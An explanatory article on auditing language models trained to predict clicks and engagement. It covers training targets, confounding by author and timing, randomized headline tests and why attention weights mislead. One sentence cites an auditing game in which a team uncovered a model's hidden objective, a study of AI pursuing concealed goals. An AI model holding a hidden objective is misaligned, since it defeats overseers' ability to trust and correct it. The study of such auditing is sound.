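# Auditing a language model trained to predict engagement: what can be found out about what it has learned

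## Models that predict engagement and what it means to audit one

An engagement predictor is a model that forecasts how many people will click, vote on, reply to or watch a piece of content. Some predictors use facts about the author and the viewer as well as the content itself. Publishers can use them to choose between headlines, and social platforms such as X use them to rank posts. The developer trains the model on past content and the reactions it got, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its forecasts fit those reactions, so nobody writes the scoring rules by hand. The trained model has heuristics, which are regularities in how it scores content, such as giving higher scores to political headlines that mention a conflict. An audit is a systematic attempt, by the developer or an outsider, to find out which heuristics a predictor uses and how strongly they affect its scores.

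### From a headline to a score

A convenient starting point for a predictor is a language model, a neural network already trained to continue text one word at a time. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) describe in detail in *LOLA* how they turned one into a predictor. They used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets). Their data came from Upworthy, a US publisher that showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015 and logged the clicks.

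Software first splits the headline into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through 32 layers of a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In each layer an operation named attention blends into every token's vector some information from earlier tokens, in proportions that the attention weights set, and a small network then reworks each vector separately. Llama's tokens can draw only on what stands before them, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole headline. Ye and colleagues took that one vector, h, from the top layer and put a single linear layer on it:

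score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The model outputs one number, the predicted click rate. In a chatbot, the vector that produces this number would instead feed a much wider layer, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Very little else changed, since training adjusted only 1.7 million parameters, 0.023% of the total.

A predictor of several actions needs one such output for each, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns each output into a probability. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) added no new layer. They asked the model whether a reader would click a headline, and the score was the difference between its raw output values for "click" and "skip" as the next word.

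The 4,096 numbers are unlabeled. A developer can print every parameter and still not know whether a question mark raises or lowers the score, so an audit is about as useful to developers as it is to outsiders.

### Two training targets

Developers mostly choose between two training targets. One is the count or probability itself. Ye and colleagues trained their model to reduce the squared error between each headline's predicted and observed click rates. But a dull headline on a gripping story also gets many clicks. Jung and An therefore gave each article its own appeal term, α, and modeled the click rate as σ(α + score), to keep the story's appeal out of the headline's score.

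The other target is the more popular of two items. The model scores both, and training raises the probability it assigns to the actual winner:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 1 and the probability that A beats B is 73%. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probability unchanged. An auditor of such a model can therefore compare two scores but can't convert either one into a number of clicks. The available data often determines whether a model is trained on pairs or on single click rates. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) trained on pairs where randomized comparisons existed, and on single click rates to simulate a publisher that had shown only one headline per article.

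The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. Jung and An trained the same 8-billion-parameter model both ways on Upworthy's tests and measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predictor scores the more popular item higher. Guessing gives 50%. On 2,892 later pairs, the model trained on counts reached 87.4% and the one trained to classify pairs reached 85.5%. These pairs had a clear winner, which raises both scores. The count-trained model picked the best headline from about four 47% of the time, compared with 25% for chance.

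### Prompting instead of training

A developer can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model which item will do better. In *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*, Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025) tried this on 13,639 YouTube videos. One model described sampled frames from each video, and another combined these frame descriptions with the video's captions, title and description into a text summary. The task was to distinguish "global big hits" from "local hits". Global big hits were in the top quarter both for views and for the number of countries where they trended, and local hits were in the bottom quarter for both. Every video had already made a trending list, so the task measures how well a model distinguishes big successes from small ones and doesn't test whether it can spot flops.

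A neural network trained on numerical representations of the videos predicted their popularity with 80% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no training on the task, reached 82%, but only when the prompt included similar videos with their known popularity and an instruction to form hypotheses about what makes videos popular. With a plain prompt it got 62.5%, compared with 54% for always choosing the larger class. Adding the trained network's prediction to the fuller prompt raised accuracy to 85.5%.

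On headlines the ranking was reversed, with the trained model ahead by a wide margin. The 8-billion-parameter model that Jung and An used picked the winner in 53.7% of pairs when they asked it which headline it would click, and in 86.5% after they trained it to match the shares of clicks that competing headlines received. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, picked the winner in 72.1% of pairs when prompted with a single question. An auditor can examine the heuristics of either kind of predictor, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same. A prompted model's leanings come from its general training and the prompt, and training on real clicks corrects them.

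### Which question an audit answers

People often confuse three questions: what the model responds to, what correlates with popularity in its training data, and what makes content popular. A sentence like "question headlines do worse" could answer any of them.

In Jung and An's pairs of Upworthy headlines, having a question mark had a correlation of −0.174 with winning, so question headlines lost more often. The model trained on click shares had nearly the same correlation in its picks (−0.176), but before that training it favored question headlines (+0.075). Inferring the untrained model's preference from the click data alone would therefore have given the wrong direction. Even the trained model did not match the data exactly. Longer headlines won somewhat more often (+0.118), and the model favored them more strongly than that (+0.160).

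Some ways of dividing a prediction among inputs give credit to a variable the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict five-year mortality from four facts about a person and left out body mass index. One method still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs. Another method, which breaks those correlations, gave it zero. Chen and colleagues defend both methods and say the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response isn't interested in any particular model. Like the loan applicant, the auditor of an engagement predictor needs to know what the model uses.

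It is even harder to learn from an audit what causes engagement. Loghmani gives the example of a rental site where listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings. The low price probably causes the bookings, and low-priced listings tend to use the word. A model trained on those records could score any listing higher for containing the word, even a luxury property, and an audit that reported this would be right about the model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a simulation in which the true causes were known. A linear model gave its five inputs weights of almost equal size, between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value, and explained 94% of the variation in the outcome, even though three of the inputs did not cause it.

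Changing the model's input and watching its prediction shows what causes the *score* to move. For the outcome in the world, it shows only an association unless further conditions hold about what the model was able to observe, as Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. Evidence on what makes people click has to come from people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) draws on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Upworthy assigned visitors at random, so a difference in clicks can be read as causal. But it is the effect of the whole headline, not just of phrasing it as a question, because the two headlines usually differ in other words as well.

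An audit shows what the model responds to. Finding what correlates with popularity requires the training data, and finding what causes it requires experiments on audiences. Knowing what the model responds to still matters a good deal on a platform that ranks by predicted engagement, because a post with a low score gets few views whether or not readers would have liked it.

### What would count as success

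The most modest result of an audit is the measured effect of a property the auditor has named. Jung and An did roughly this for seven headline features, including digits, negation and the word "you". Such a measurement is useful and takes fairly little effort, but it can't reveal a heuristic that nobody thought to look for.

Discovering properties that nobody has named is harder, but automated searches for them exist. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) lists hypotheses about headlines that a system generated and tested, including that narrative elements such as characters and conflict bring more clicks. The system searched records of what readers preferred, so an auditor would have to run the search on a model's scores instead.

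The most ambitious result is a surrogate, a readable list of heuristics with weights that reproduces the predictor's scores on new content. If the list gets the scores right, little of importance can be missing from it, at least for content of the kind tested. *Understanding Virality* (Gupta, Sahney and colleagues, 2025) sorted the sights and sounds of 11,000 short educational videos into 20 readable clusters, such as fast cuts or energetic music, and predicted engagement from those alone. A model built from decision trees, which can let the effect of one property depend on another, explained 61% of the variation and ordered 76.3% of pairs correctly. Its rank correlation with real engagement was 0.71, against 0.42 for linear regression, which gives every property one fixed weight. The paper predicted the behavior of viewers, which is noisier than the output of a model, so a surrogate for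 a predictor could do better than this. The gap between the two methods still suggests that a simple list with fixed weights may miss how heuristics interact.

### Black-box and white-box access

Access partly determines how much of this an auditor can attempt. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and read the scores. White-box access adds the model's weights, its architecture and the values it computes internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places gray-box access, which gives a partial view of the internals, between the two. It hands source code, training data and internal test results a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Outside auditors of leading AI systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Someone studying a social platform from outside may have even less, because users see the order of posts but not the scores behind it.

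The benefit of more access depends on the audit task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access in steps, from the output alone to all the hidden layers, and also varied the number of queries and the size of the network that analyzed the results. Access mattered less than queries and computing power for estimating how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, but it was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to a different input as the real one.

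Neither task involved an engagement predictor. But the average effect of a named property is also a difference between two averages, so black-box access with many queries should help a lot in measuring it. The evidence suggests that discovery calls for more access. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

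### An example predictor with a known rule

No auditor has the true rule of a real predictor to check against, so an invented one makes a useful test case. It scores headlines by three yes/no properties. Half of all headlines mention a conflict (C = 1), half contain a number (N = 1), and 30% are about politics (P = 1). The properties are independent, so political headlines mention conflicts no more often than others do. The rule is:

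score = 0.4N + C(1.3P − 0.3)

| Headline | Without a number | With a number |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict, any topic | 0 | 0.4 |
| Conflict, politics | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Conflict, not politics | −0.3 | 0.1 |

A number in a headline always adds 0.4 to the score. Conflict adds 1.0 if the headline is about politics and subtracts 0.3 otherwise, while politics without conflict adds nothing. So "Senators clash over 3 budget amendments" scores 1.4, and "Neighbors feud over a garden hedge" scores −0.3.

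An auditor could easily miss this rule, even though it fits on one line. Averaged over all headlines, the effect of conflict is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0.09, less than a quarter of the effect of a number. An auditor who measured only that average might well drop conflict from the list, although it determines the highest and lowest scores in the table. The average is correct, but it is not the effect of conflict on any individual headline. A surrogate with one fixed weight per property has the same problem. Its best weights are 0.09 for conflict, 0.4 for a number and 0.65 for politics, and they account for about 60% of the variance in the scores. The other 40% comes from the combination of conflict and politics, which separate weights cannot express.

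## Finding out what the training data could have taught the model

An audit can begin with the posts and reactions that the developer trained the model on, before anyone examines the model itself. How popular a post becomes depends on what it contains, when it goes up, who posts it, and luck. A publisher choosing between two headlines cares only about the content. But the reactions in the training data reflect all four, and a model that reads only text can still learn a good deal about authors, timing and luck.

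### How author and timing get into a text-only model

Style and topic carry information about who wrote a text, so a model that never sees a byline can still learn which phrases are typical of an outlet with millions of followers and give those phrases high scores. The outlet's fame is then a confounder. It affects popularity and is correlated with the phrases, so the phrases seem to have an effect on popularity that they don't have.

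The example predictor adds 0.4 to the score of any headline with a number, and it could have learned this even if readers don't care about numbers. Suppose half of the training headlines come from a famous outlet, whose headlines do better by 1.0 whatever they say. This outlet puts a number in 70% of its headlines, and the others do so in 30% of theirs. The famous outlet then accounts for 70% of the headlines with a number and 30% of those without one. So headlines with a number do better on average by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a model trained on the text alone learns that weight. Comparing headlines from the same outlet would show that numbers make no difference to readers.

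A model can also learn the effect of timing from text. Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017), in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, found that posts in r/aww, a Reddit forum for pictures of cute animals, averaged about 64 net upvotes when posted around 6 a.m. and about 93 when posted an hour later. A title that includes "good morning" partly indicates when it was posted. Average votes also seemed to rise from year to year, which would associate words that became popular later with higher votes. Text can also be correlated with content the model doesn't see, such as the video a title describes or the story under a headline.

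What a model can learn also depends on how the developer counts popularity. Ibrahim, Dalloua and colleagues (2026), in *AraEngage*, studied 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts from 2,451 pages. Long posts had the highest average engagement, but short posts did better in a model of engagement per follower that also adjusted for page category and other features. The reversal may have occurred because large pages write longer posts, or because of the adjustment for other features. Ibrahim and colleagues introduced the per-follower measure and the adjustment together, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

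### How much of popularity is luck

Normally nobody can measure how much luck contributed to a post's success, because each post has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running several histories in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started from zero.

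The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who chose alone. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but most songs could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

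Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have marketing and media attention. A platform that shows popular posts first also resembles their second experiment. A lot of the engagement in its logs should therefore depend on luck, which no model could predict from the post.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict retweets for 852 million tweets with links, measuring success by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. Models that used content features alone had an R² well below 0.05. Using basic facts about the user, such as follower count, brought it close to 0.2, and adding the user's past retweets raised it to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, on the tweets for which every feature was available.

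The content features were crude by current standards (the linked site, its subject category, a topic label), so a language model could probably extract more information from the text. It is less likely that any model would get close to 1. Martin and colleagues also simulated the spread of posts through a network like Twitter's. Perfect knowledge of every post's quality allowed much better predictions, but even small errors in that knowledge sharply reduced accuracy.

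### Noisy outcomes can still teach definite heuristics

One might expect a model trained on such noisy data to have only vague preferences, but that doesn't follow. Martin and colleagues write success as

s = f(q) + ε

where q covers everything stable about the post and its author, f(q) is the average success at that level, and ε is luck, which averages zero. A model trained to reduce squared error moves toward f, because luck cancels out over many posts. Luck still limits accuracy, since even a perfect f can't predict ε.

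The example predictor shows that training data can determine a weight precisely even when individual headlines' clicks are hard to predict. Suppose its formula gives the average popularity of each kind of headline, and each headline's actual popularity also depends on luck, with a standard deviation of 1. The formula's scores have a variance of about 0.22 and the luck has a variance of 1, so even a model that used the exact formula would have an R² of only 0.22/1.22, or 0.18. But with 40,000 training headlines, half of them containing a number, we can estimate the 0.4 weight for a number with a standard error of about 0.01. The weight is fixed once training ends, so the same headline always gets the same score, however unpredictable its clicks are.

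An earlier Twitter model that Martin and colleagues discuss explained only about 34% of the variation in how far individual posts spread, yet its predictions matched average outcomes almost perfectly (R² of 0.98).

Chance distorts the averages for rare properties more than for common ones. If only 50 of the training headlines contain some word, the standard error of their average is about 0.16, so chance alone could easily give the word an apparent effect of 0.2 in either direction. A model that fits this chance effect has a real heuristic, which an audit should find, but another model trained on a fresh sample of headlines probably wouldn't have it. A single extremely popular headline can also create an apparent effect for the words it contains.

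### Training a baseline on author and time alone

The simplest check is to train one model on everything except the content, then measure how much better a full model predicts. Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026) did this for brands in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*. They collected 32,456 Facebook posts from 162 furniture brands and predicted the logarithm of a weighted sum of reactions, comments and shares. Their main model was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and is not a language model. It used 172 features that software had extracted from the text, the images and the brand's posting history.

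A model given only the brand's identity reached an R² of 0.688, while the full model reached 0.8178. An auditor who looked only at the full model could easily credit wording and pictures with accuracy that comes mostly from brand identity. The gain of 0.13 is still substantial, at about 42% of the variation that brand identity left unexplained.

Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to content, which somewhat overstates its role, because the full model also used each post's age and how often the brand posted, and 53 of its features described a post relative to the brand's own history. These relative features show how a confounder can work. More hashtags raised the predicted engagement, but using more than the brand normally did lowered it. Plausibly, successful brands use more hashtags, but adding hashtags doesn't make a brand successful. An audit that measured only the overall association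 would get the direction of the effect wrong for anyone editing a post.

If the text makes the author easy to recognize, and the author alone predicts popularity well, a text-only model's accuracy can't show that it has learned anything about good writing. A quick test is to average the model's scores for each author and check whether the averages correlate with the authors' follower counts.

The size of the problem varies by platform. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty, 2025) compared how well different sources of information predicted virality for 46,578 memes. The measure was how well a model picks out rare hits, on which guessing would score about 0.05 and a perfect model 1. A language model trained on the memes' text scored 0.13, which leaves little predictive ability for an auditor to explain. Features of the author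 and community scored 0.35, but this is not a clean author baseline, because they included some signals from after posting, such as how long a meme stayed on Reddit's "New" page. Early engagement alone reached 0.54, and everything together reached 0.65, two hours after posting.

### Testing on later posts and on new authors

Developers usually hold back some posts for testing and often pick them at random, which can make a model look better than it is. Dubach's *Social Media Success Prediction* describes a model that predicted from the title alone whether a post on Hacker News, a technology forum, would reach 100 points. On a random split, the model had a 71.4% chance of scoring a random post that reached 100 points above a random one that didn't. When Dubach trained it on older posts and tested it on newer ones, this fell to 69.3%. Several people often post the same story within days, and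 the random split had put near-copies in both the training and test sets. One of the model's two components had mostly been matching these copies, and it contributed almost nothing on the later posts.

The drop in accuracy was small in this case, but it can be larger where tastes change. When Hessel and colleagues tested their models on pairs of posts from outside the training period, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.7% in a makeup forum and rose slightly in two of their six forums.

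Testing on later posts doesn't stop a model from predicting engagement by recognizing the author, because authors keep posting in the same style. Preventing this requires a split in which no author appears in both the training and test data. Ibrahim and colleagues split their posts at random, so they warn that their R² of 0.38 applies to new posts from pages in the training data, not to new pages. The same limitation applies to the furniture study, where a model could predict from brand identity only because the same brands appeared in training and testing.

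### Comparing posts with the same audience and timing

A stricter check uses pairs of posts that had nearly the same chance of success apart from their content. Hessel and colleagues paired pictures posted close together in the same Reddit forum, within 30 seconds in the two largest forums and within two hours in the smallest. A model given only the posting times picked the more popular post 50% to 51% of the time, so the pairing had removed the effect of timing.

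The effect of the author remained, so the researchers measured it separately. The authors' past activity and success predicted 55% to 68% of the winners, depending on the forum, while the picture and caption together predicted 63% to 68%. Content was the better predictor in five of the six forums. The exception was a nail art forum, where authors have more of a reputation. In r/aww, by contrast, about 60% of the posts came from people who had posted there at most three times. These results differ greatly from those for Twitter and furniture brands, which is a reason not to apply an estimate of the author's influence on one platform to another.

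Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, held the author fixed as well. Twitter users often post the same link twice with different wording, which gave the researchers 11,404 usable pairs by the same author about the same link. To decide which pairs to trust, the researchers looked at cases where someone had posted identical text twice. The two copies got similar numbers of retweets when they were posted within 12 hours of each other and the author had more than 5,000 followers, so the researchers kept only pairs that met both conditions.

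They then took a model trained on ordinary, unpaired tweets. It could tell the most retweeted tweets from the least retweeted with 98.8% accuracy, using the words, the author's follower count and the time of posting. Its accuracy on the matched pairs was only 55.9%, which shows that almost everything it had learned was about the author and the topic.

The follower count can't help to choose between two tweets by the same author, but removing it and retraining didn't improve the result, so the words themselves must have carried the confounders. The words that this model scored highest included "bieber", "fans" and "teen". A model trained on the matched pairs gave high scores to "breaking", "official" and "please". It picked the winner 66.5% of the time, while the people tested averaged about 61%.

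This is probably the clearest warning in the literature to auditors of text-only models that a very accurate model's heuristics can have almost nothing to do with wording. The experiment would also be harder to repeat now. Twitter then showed tweets in strict chronological order, whereas a platform that ranks posts gives the two versions different numbers of views, partly based on an earlier model's scores.

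Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, took a similar approach to Reddit posts that share YouTube videos under titles the posters chose. The best test would compare two posts of the same video in the same forum at about the same time, but filtering 24.1 million posts left only 1,883 such pairs. Hu and colleagues tested prediction on pairs of different videos posted to the same forum within six minutes of each other, and did not test the same-video pairs separately. In "similar" pairs, the videos belonged to the same category and neither had more than twice the other's views. In "inverse" pairs, the post with the less-viewed video did better.

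| Method | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the pairs | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Choosing the earlier post | 53.3% | 58.0% |
| Choosing the more-viewed video | 25.6% | 57.5% |

(The first column averages three ways of splitting the data; the second comes from the split by date.)

BERT, a small language model from 2018, did much better than GPT-4o, which had no training on the task and scored not far above chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its result is weak evidence of what prompting can achieve today.

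The 74% is weaker evidence that wording matters than it appears. Hu and colleagues chose the inverse pairs by their outcome. Picking the more-viewed video was right in only 1.7% of them, so a model that could guess from a title which video had fewer views would do very well without having learned what makes a title good. The similar pairs don't have this problem, and BERT did about as well on them. But in these pairs, too, the titles describe different videos, and the author was not held fixed. The result shows that titles carry a lot of information about which video will win, but not how much of it comes from the wording and how much from the video's subject. The 66.5% that Tan and colleagues got with the same author and the same link is a better guide to wording alone, though their model was much simpler.

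### Why randomized headline tests are better data

Matching controls only for the confounders that somebody thought to match on, while random assignment also controls for the rest, because it makes the groups who see each version alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Upworthy's headline tests used random assignment, which makes them unusually useful for both training and auditing a model.

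*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes the full collection of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 versions, about 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. In each test, Upworthy randomized "packages" for a single article, each consisting of a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt. The packages in a test share an article, a publisher and a period, but their images can differ, so an auditor who wants the effect of the headline alone has to compare packages with the same image. The image files are gone, but the archive records which packages used the same image.

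Chance still affects the results, but it is much easier to handle. Nothing in a package showed visitors what earlier visitors had chosen, so early luck couldn't build on itself as it did in the music experiment. The remaining variation due to chance is ordinary sampling error, which an auditor can calculate. The average package got about 3,600 views and 54 clicks. Two such packages would have to differ by nearly 40% in clicks for a single test to reliably detect the difference, so an auditor needs many tests to draw conclusions about a type of headline.

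Matias and colleagues reported in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024) that randomization probably also failed in 7,004 tests, 22% of the total, between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. The system that delivered the web pages seems to have sent everyone the same package for a while and then switched to another. People who saw different packages had therefore visited at different times, which makes timing a confounder again. Matias and colleagues advise leaving these tests out of any causal analysis. The archive's website says the fault didn't materially change the findings of six earlier peer-reviewed studies.

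Even when a test is sound, only comparisons within it are reliable. Upworthy's staff believed that the audience could change a lot from day to day. If an article about a celebrity spread widely, for example, that celebrity's admirers could briefly make up most of the visitors. A model trained on raw click rates from all the tests together could pick up these changes in audience, along with the appeal of each story. It is safer to train the model on differences in click rate between packages in the same test.

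An auditor can use the same comparisons after training. If the model scores one of two headlines higher but random visitors clicked on the other more, either the model's heuristic is wrong for that pair or the test result was due to chance. Over many pairs, the effects of chance average out and consistent errors remain. Matias and colleagues randomly divided the archive into subsets for this kind of work, so an auditor can look for patterns in 4,873 tests and check them on 22,743 others.

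The archive has several limitations. Upworthy's writers tested only the packages they thought would do best, with no neutral headline for comparison, and its editors watched the results come in and decided when to stop each test. The headlines come from one US site more than ten years ago, and many publishers have since copied their style. The archive also records only click totals, so it can't show which headlines make people reply or share, or how readers' tastes differ. A social platform's ranking model has to predict both.

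## Reading attention weights and word-level scores

Checking the training data narrows down what a model could have learned, but an auditor has to examine the model itself to find out what it did learn. In many published analyses, the first step is to look for the words in a title that the model relied on. Attention weights seem to show this, and they are easy to get because a transformer computes them every time it scores a text. Attribution methods take more work, because they divide the score among the words or properties of a text, using the model's gradients or the change in its output when part of the text is removed.

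### What an attention weight measures

Take the title "Senate delays vote". The model starts with one vector per word, and attention replaces each vector with a blend of all three. To update "delays", the model compares its vector with every vector in the title, including its own, and gets three similarity values. Suppose these are 1 for "Senate", 2 for "delays" and 0 for "vote". The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

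- Senate: e¹/(e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.24
- delays: e²/(e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.67
- vote: e⁰/(e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.09

The new vector for "delays" is then 24% "Senate", 67% "delays" and 9% "vote". The model does the same for the other two words, so this title has nine weights. Before comparing the word vectors, a standard transformer multiplies them by two learned matrices. One produces a "query" for the word the model is updating, and the other produces a "key" for each word it might draw on. Training adjusts these matrices, so the weights can come to reflect the task. Llama-3-8B, the model behind several headline predictors, has 32 attention operations in each of its 32 layers, so it produces 1,024 tables of weights for every headline.

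An attention weight measures how much of a word's vector goes into the blend, but not how the blend affects the score. Suppose a linear layer computes the score from the new vector for "delays", and that with a weight of 1, "Senate" would contribute −2 to the score, "delays" 0.1 and "vote" 1. After weighting, the contributions are about −0.5, 0.07 and 0.09. "Delays" gets the most attention but has the least effect on the score, while "Senate" has the largest effect and lowers it.

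### Popular words from a Reddit model

Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2022), in *Judging a book by its cover*, used attention weights to study what makes posts popular in 16 Reddit communities. They paired 2017 posts from the same community that went up within 30 minutes of each other. In each pair, the more popular post had a vote score at least twice the other's and at least 20 points higher. The number of pairs ranged from about 3,000 in r/sports to 142,000 in r/politics.

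Each community has its own small model. For each word of a title, the model looks up a 300-number vector in GloVe, a published set of word vectors. A single attention layer blends these vectors, a filter passes over groups of neighboring words, and a final layer combines the results into one score. Training penalized the model whenever it gave the less popular of two titles the higher score.

| Community | Logistic regression on words | BERT, mostly frozen | Attention model |
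|---|---|---|---|
| r/funny | 56.0% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| r/aww | 59.7% | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| r/politics | 61.2% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| r/science | 62.0% | 67.3% | 69.5% |
| r/relationships | 69.5% | 74.7% | 75.6% |

The table shows pairwise accuracy for five of the communities, including the lowest and highest results. The attention model did at least as well as every alternative in all 16 communities. The comparison with BERT is not quite fair, though, because the researchers trained only BERT's last layers.

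These accuracies don't isolate the effect of wording. The two titles in a pair belong to different posts, so a model can pick the winner by recognizing the better story, even though Weissburg and colleagues describe the post itself as fixed. They also didn't control for the author, reasoning that Reddit has no strong system of followers. But authors' past records helped predict winners in the Reddit forums that Hessel and colleagues studied.

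The researchers then retrained each model on all its data and listed the words with the highest attention weights. In r/pics the list included "married", "diet", "lbs" and "filmed", and they concluded that this community favors personal stories about health and weight loss over beautiful pictures. In r/depression it included "isolate", "hug", "dog" and "cat", which they read as a mixture of distress and support. They describe these words as, in theory, "the most effective captioning tools" for making a post more popular.

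### Why the lists don't show what raises a score

An attention weight is never negative, so a list of high weights doesn't show which words raise the score and which lower it. The logistic regression in the same study does, because it gives each word a single positive or negative weight. Its two strongest words for r/politics were "Korea" (−0.22) and "North" (−0.21), and 9 of its top 20 words had negative weights. If the attention model had also learned that titles about North Korea do badly, "Korea" could still have appeared near the top of its list.

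The two lists for r/politics have only "neutrality" and "Fox" in common. Weissburg and colleagues take this as a sign that their model learned more discriminating words. It is at least as likely that attention weights and regression weights measure different things. "Las" tops the attention list, presumably because a gunman killed dozens of people in Las Vegas in October 2017, but adding "Las" to a title would not make it more popular.

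The paper doesn't define the numbers on the list. A single attention weight can't exceed 1, but "Las" has 4.49 and all 20 words are above 2.9, so the numbers must be sums of some kind, perhaps of all the weights a word receives within one title.

A more basic problem is in the formula that the paper gives for its attention layer:

SelfAttention(M) = softmax(MMᵀ/√d) M

M is the table of word vectors for the title, with one row per word, and d is 300. The formula compares the word vectors directly, without the learned query and key matrices, so the weights depend only on those vectors. What we can learn from the weights therefore depends on whether training changed the vectors.

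If the GloVe vectors stayed as published, the attention weights were fixed before training started. They would contain no information about Reddit votes, and all 16 models would give the same title the same weights. Words with long vectors would tend to get high weights, since a word's similarity to itself is the square of its vector's length. If training changed the vectors, the weights could reflect popularity, but only indirectly, because the same 300 numbers would determine both how much attention a word gets and what the later layers receive from it.

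The paper doesn't say which of these happened, but it shows a title in which "Trump" gets more attention in the model for r/The_Donald than in the one for r/politics. This would be impossible with fixed vectors and the published formula, so training must have changed either the vectors or matrices in the attention layer that the formula leaves out. The reported size of about 500,000 parameters suggests extra matrices, since training 300 numbers for each of just 2,000 words would exceed that total. This is weak evidence, because the paper is inconsistent about model sizes. Its text says the model has about a quarter as many parameters as one of the alternatives, but its table lists 500,000 for the model and 600,000 for that alternative.

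The formula also affects the researchers' graphs of which words provide context for which. Its similarity values are symmetric, so "puppy" is as similar to "new" as "new" is to "puppy". Any difference between the two directions comes from the softmax step, which divides by a different total for each word. With separate query and key matrices, the similarity values themselves could differ by direction, so the direction of an arrow could mean more.

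Even if the weights had reflected popularity perfectly, the filter and the final layer would still determine how each word affects the score. The study doesn't report the most direct check, which would be to delete a word from many titles and see whether the scores rise or fall.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2022, researchers had been arguing for three years about what attention weights can explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the most attention are responsible for a model's output. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, which process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector at each position. A single attention layer then averages these vectors to make a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, finding diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about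 news articles.

One experiment compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word, and the change in output after deleting the word. It measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On one set of newsgroup posts, both correlations were below 0.15. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

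Attention agreed far better with gradients (about 0.65 on film reviews) in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because the vector at each position in a BiLSTM already contains information from the surrounding words. A high weight at "waste" therefore doesn't mean that the model used only that word. This should be a bigger problem in a 32-layer transformer, which mixes the vectors again in every layer.

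Their other experiments changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. Records that indicated diabetes, usually through a few telling words, were an exception, and changing the attention did change the output for them.

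Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to these interventions. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and replacing them by hand produces weights that the model would never compute. The search also had too much freedom, because film reviews in the data averaged 179 tokens, which left about 179 weights to adjust separately for each review and only one output to preserve. And finding another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

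They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Uniform weights.** They retrained each model with equal attention on every word. On film reviews, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.902 to 0.879, and on one news dataset from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much about a model that barely needs it. For diabetes the drop was larger, from 0.775 to 0.706.
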